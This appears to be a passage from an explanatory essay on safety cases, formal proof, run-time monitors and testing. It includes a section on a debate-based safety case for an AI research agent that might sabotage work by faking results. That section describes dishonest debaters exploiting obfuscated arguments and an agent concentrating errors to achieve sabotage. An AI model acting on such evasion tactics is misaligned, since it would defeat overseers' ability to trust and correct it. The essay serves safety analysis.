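Barrett and colleagues calculated how confident an assessor would have to be in each component of a small fragment of a safety case, where the main claim depends on all seven components. To be 95 percent confident overall, the assessor must be about 99.3 percent confident in each component, because 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. Barrett and colleagues expect this to be very hard to achieve, especially for judgements about the future, and harder still for a complete safety case.

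They suggest that several different arguments for the same component might help. Two independent arguments with 92 percent confidence each would together give about 99.4 percent. A second proof could serve as one of these arguments if the component is a mathematical claim about software, but not if it is a forecast of what attackers will try next year.

### A safety case built on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, gives theory a larger role. It covers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The agent works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, in a data centre with no outside connection, and then delivers a research paper. The developers reset the data centre before the next task.

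The supervisors train the agent through debate because it may know more than they do. One AI, the prover, breaks its answer into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, assigns each a probability. A program that imitates human judges helps determine the rewards. The designers want honesty to be the best strategy for both debaters at equilibrium, where neither can raise its expected reward by changing its policy.

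Nobody can check every answer directly, so the sketch compares the debate with an imaginary computation called *M*. This computation would explore every possible argument and counterargument and ask the simulated judges about each path. It would take far too long to run, but if the debate gives nearly the same answers as *M*, and *M* is nearly always right, the debate is too. The complete argument needs the following steps:

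| Step | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Debaters with limited computing power can play at equilibrium | A theorem |
| Training has settled down | Measurements of diminishing returns and a look at the outputs |
| It has settled at the intended equilibrium | "Exploration guarantees", which nobody yet knows how to provide |
| At equilibrium, the debate closely matches *M* | A theorem |
| *M* is mostly right | Theoretical arguments, trial debates with people, and an unproved assumption of stability |
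| Errors stay rare in use | Continued training, with evidence that it is set up correctly |
| Rare errors cannot add up to sabotage | An analysis of possible attacks and a calculation |

Exploration guarantees address the possibility that a debater avoids strategies that would earn a high reward, so that training cannot reinforce them. Stability means that small changes in the probabilities fed into *M* do not change its answer. If stability fails, the proposed debate gives no answer, which makes it less useful but not unsafe. *M* may also be wrong for reasons unrelated to computing power. For example, a debater might define the same word differently in two subclaims, and a judge who sees only one subclaim would not notice.

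The two theorems show why the choice of model matters. An earlier result showed that debaters with unlimited computing power can, with optimal play, help a judge with limited time answer an enormous class of questions. Such debaters can find any flaw in an argument. Real debaters may face an "obfuscated argument", whose flaw would take them far too long to find, and a dishonest debater can exploit this. Only the rival model, which limits the debaters' computing power, includes this danger.

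Even a theorem about limited debaters would not show that ordinary training finds the equilibrium in a reasonable time. Buhl and colleagues cite a proof that algorithms can quickly solve games small enough to write out as a table, but debate is not such a game. They acknowledge that the required time may scale poorly, because turning intuitive knowledge into explicit arguments could take enormous trees of subclaims.

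The last step also depends on a modeling assumption. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per task, 1 percent of its actions are bad on average, and sabotage requires 50 bad actions in a task. The agent then takes 10 bad actions per task on average. If errors are independent, the chance of 50 or more is below one in 10¹⁷. If the agent can concentrate its errors in a few tasks, the average guarantees only that the chance is at most 10/50, or 20 percent. Buhl and colleagues treat the remaining errors as potentially coordinated, so the calculation that assumes independence would be wrong for the safety case.

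They concluded in 2025 that the argument was not strong with the techniques then available. They suggested combining it with evidence about the system's behaviour or internal workings, which might make a decent safety case even if each argument has flaws.

### Whether the difficulty moves into the world model

Critics of Guaranteed Safe AI doubt that proofs can achieve much in the physical world. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, which *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes at length, argues that proofs concern only simplified and uncertain descriptions of the world. Dickson's example is the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but no guarantee that the landing would succeed or that a defective transistor would not stop the computer. Dickson adds that a guarantee about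 the world would also require detailed data on the starting conditions.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who supports formal verification as one method among several, says that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would prefer to spend that effort on direct threat modelling, listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or would not happen. Hatfield-Dodds also says that if a proof treats computer arithmetic as real-number arithmetic, its conclusions will be completely irrelevant, but Murray's results for ordinary networks suggest that this is too strong.

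*In response to critiques* answers that a model can be conservative instead of exact. A conservative model permits everything the real system might do, and possibly more. For example, a model that specifies only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees can support a proof without predicting the temperature. A conservative model also does not need exact starting conditions if it covers all the possible ones.

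The warehouse robot shows both the strength and the drawback of this reply. If the model assumes only that the brakes achieve a deceleration of at least 1 metre per second squared, a 3-metre braking rule is safe on both wet and dry floors. To cover an oily floor, the designers might have to lower the limit to 0.1, and the robot would then need 21 metres to stop. It would be safe but useless in most warehouses. Someone also has to establish that no floor in the building is worse than the limit, because this is a fact about the building that can't be proved from the model.

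So the difficulty moves into the world model, but it can become smaller. Establishing a minimum braking performance is easier than predicting exactly how a robot will stop. There are fewer such limits in biology. Hatfield-Dodds cites a proposal to require DNA synthesis machines to prove that the DNA they make is safe for humans, and objects that biologists do not know enough about the human body to state what the proof would need. A conservative model would then have to treat nearly all unfamiliar DNA as dangerous.

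*In response to critiques* also points out that every approach to AI safety makes assumptions about the world, and that this one at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write the assumptions down, though writing them down does not make them true. Threat modelling is less of an alternative than Hatfield-Dodds implies, because a team needs it to decide what a world model must include and which of its assumptions to replace.

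### Checking assumptions while the system runs

A run-time monitor compares measurements from a working system with what the model permits. If they disagree, the system switches to a safer mode. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, gives the example of a self-driving car whose developers validated it for a certain range of conditions. The car has to detect when visibility or road conditions leave that range and determine what this means for safe driving.

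ModelPlex, a method by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, derives three monitors from a proved model of a machine and its surroundings. The first checks a condition on two successive measurements, which holds only if the model permits the system to move from one to the next. ModelPlex derives this condition by proof, so the monitor does not depend on a programmer's reading of the model. The second checks each of the controller's decisions before the machine carries it out, and the third checks whether the decision would still be safe if the machine's motion departed from the model by a limited amount.

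Suppose the warehouse robot's model assumes a deceleration of exactly 2 metres per second squared. While the robot brakes, its speed should fall by 0.2 metres per second every tenth of a second. On the wet floor it falls by only 0.1, so the monitor detects the mismatch almost at once. But if the robot applied its 2-metre braking rule at the last moment, it has already travelled 1 metre during the delay before braking. It has about 1 metre left and needs 2 metres to stop, so the warning comes too late.

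A useful monitor has to warn while a safe response is still possible. The robot could briefly test its brakes when it is far from any wall and limit its speed to 1 metre per second if the floor is slippery. At that speed it covers half a metre during the delay and half a metre while braking, so the 2-metre rule is safe even on the wet floor. This approach could still fail if there is a wet patch right beside the wall.

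*In response to critiques* describes a related design, the black-box simplex architecture, which pairs an advanced controller with a simpler, more cautious one. Before the advanced controller takes any action, a checker confirms that the cautious one could still bring the system to safety afterwards. The checker only has to look a few steps ahead, which partly answers Dickson's objection that guarantees will cover only short periods. The design still needs a model accurate enough to show that recovery is possible.

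The monitor should test the same condition that the proof assumes. Zou warns that monitors, simulators and safety cases may each define the limits of safe operation differently. If a proof assumes visibility of at least 100 metres but the monitor warns only below 50, the car can drive without a valid guarantee when visibility is between 50 and 100 metres. A monitor also cannot check every assumption from measurements. For example, the robot's sensors cannot reveal that the specification omits people.

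### What a reviewer should find on the page

The record should state the full safety claim for each model, including its quantifiers, and then list the assumptions the models share and those that differ. In *Software Safety Arguments*, Weaver, McDermid and Kelly recommend judging evidence by its relevance, coverage and independence. Coverage is easy to overstate because two methods that each certify half of a set of images may certify the same half, so the record should identify which cases each proof covers.

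The safety case should also record failed proof attempts. ONR expects it to report what the independent inspectors found and how the operator resolved it, in a form that others can audit. In one assessment, ONR recorded significant shortfalls in the production excellence of the FirmSys control platform, along with a programme of work to address them. An entry for a failed proof can likewise record what went wrong, what the team changed and whether the change narrowed the claim.

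For each proof, the record should also list its defeaters, which are facts that would invalidate the proof or make it insufficient. Bloomfield and Rushby ask a team to answer each defeater or accept it openly as a remaining doubt. The team can stop work on the case when it is confident that no remaining credible objection would change the decision. Barrett and colleagues recommend that people outside the company search for defeaters, since developers have blind spots about their own systems.

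The last entry is the condition for withdrawing the claim. It should name something people can observe and someone who must act on it. For a network from an outside supplier, a program could compare a fingerprint of the weights with the recorded one at each startup and suspend the claim if they differ.

The table below applies this to a robustness claim about one image. The numbers are illustrative. The margin is 2, the Lipschitz constant is 6 and the radius is 0.3, as in the earlier example, and the rounding bounds add up to 0.05. The failed attempts come from Murray's experiments.

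| Entry | Real-number model | 32-bit model |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | For every change of size up to 0.3, the exact network gives the image the same label | For every such change, the network as the computer runs it gives the same label |
| Check | 2 > 6 × 0.3 = 1.8 | 2 > 1.8 + 0.05 = 1.85 |
| Replaced assumption | Arithmetic is exact | Operations round within known limits, and no number overflows |
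| Shared assumptions | The weights and the constant 6 are correct, attackers cannot change the image by more than 0.3, and a stable label is what safety requires | The same |
| Failed attempts | Without a rounding allowance, the check issued false certificates for networks running in 32-bit arithmetic | In 16-bit arithmetic, the check certified no images |
| Defeaters | The margin can change faster than the constant allows | The same, or a rounding error larger than its bound, or an overflow |
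| Withdraw the claim if | The weights change | The weights, number format, chip or software library changes, or anyone finds a smaller change that alters the label |

The completed table shows that the two proofs are not separate argument legs. The 32-bit proof takes its Lipschitz constant from the real-number model, so an error in that constant would invalidate both proofs. It extends the real-number proof to the deployed network, and the safety case should count the two as one leg. A search for label changes on the deployed network would not use the constant, so it could form part of a second leg, although a search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence than a proof.

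### When to test instead of proving again

A project called SHOLIS gives some evidence on how proof and testing compare. It produced a shipboard computer system that advises the crew on whether helicopter operations are safe, and it was the first attempt to meet every requirement of the interim version of Defence Standard 00-55. *Fault Breakdown* reports how many of the faults each phase found and how much of the project's effort it took:

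| Phase | Share of faults found | Share of effort | Faults per unit of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs about the specification | 16% | 2.5% | 6.4 |
| System validation test | 21.5% | 9.5% | 2.3 |
| Proofs about the code | 5.25% | 4.5% | 1.2 |
| Unit test (testing small parts separately) | 15.75% | 25% | 0.6 |

*SHOLIS Analysis* notes that proofs about the specification were the most efficient phase at finding faults, although testing found most of them. Later phases could find only what earlier ones had missed, and the figures do not show how serious each fault was. Even so, they suggest proving properties of the specification early and testing the whole system before doing further proofs about the code.

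Testing is also the better choice when the remaining doubt concerns something measurable that both proofs assume, such as the condition of a warehouse floor, or when the claim is modest and the conditions of use are well known. According to ONR, supporting a failure probability of one in 10,000 with 99 percent confidence takes about 46,000 failure-free tests. At one test per second, that takes 13 hours, while a claim of one in a billion would take about 146 years.

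When failures must be very rare, testing has to be combined with other evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the requirement that an aircraft system fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. With no prior evidence, testing would take about 115,000 years. But if engineers are already 95 percent confident that the system has no critical faults, then after a period of testing without failures they can expect about ten times as long without a critical failure. A proof can add to that initial confidence, and a second proof is worth the effort if it raises confidence more than the same time spent on testing would.

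A team can often turn a formal claim into a test, although random tests are a poor substitute for a proof when attackers choose the inputs. Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a widely used library that takes a property a program should always have and searches for inputs that violate it. Running such a search on the deployed system before attempting a second proof takes little effort, and a single confirmed violation would save the team from trying to prove something false.
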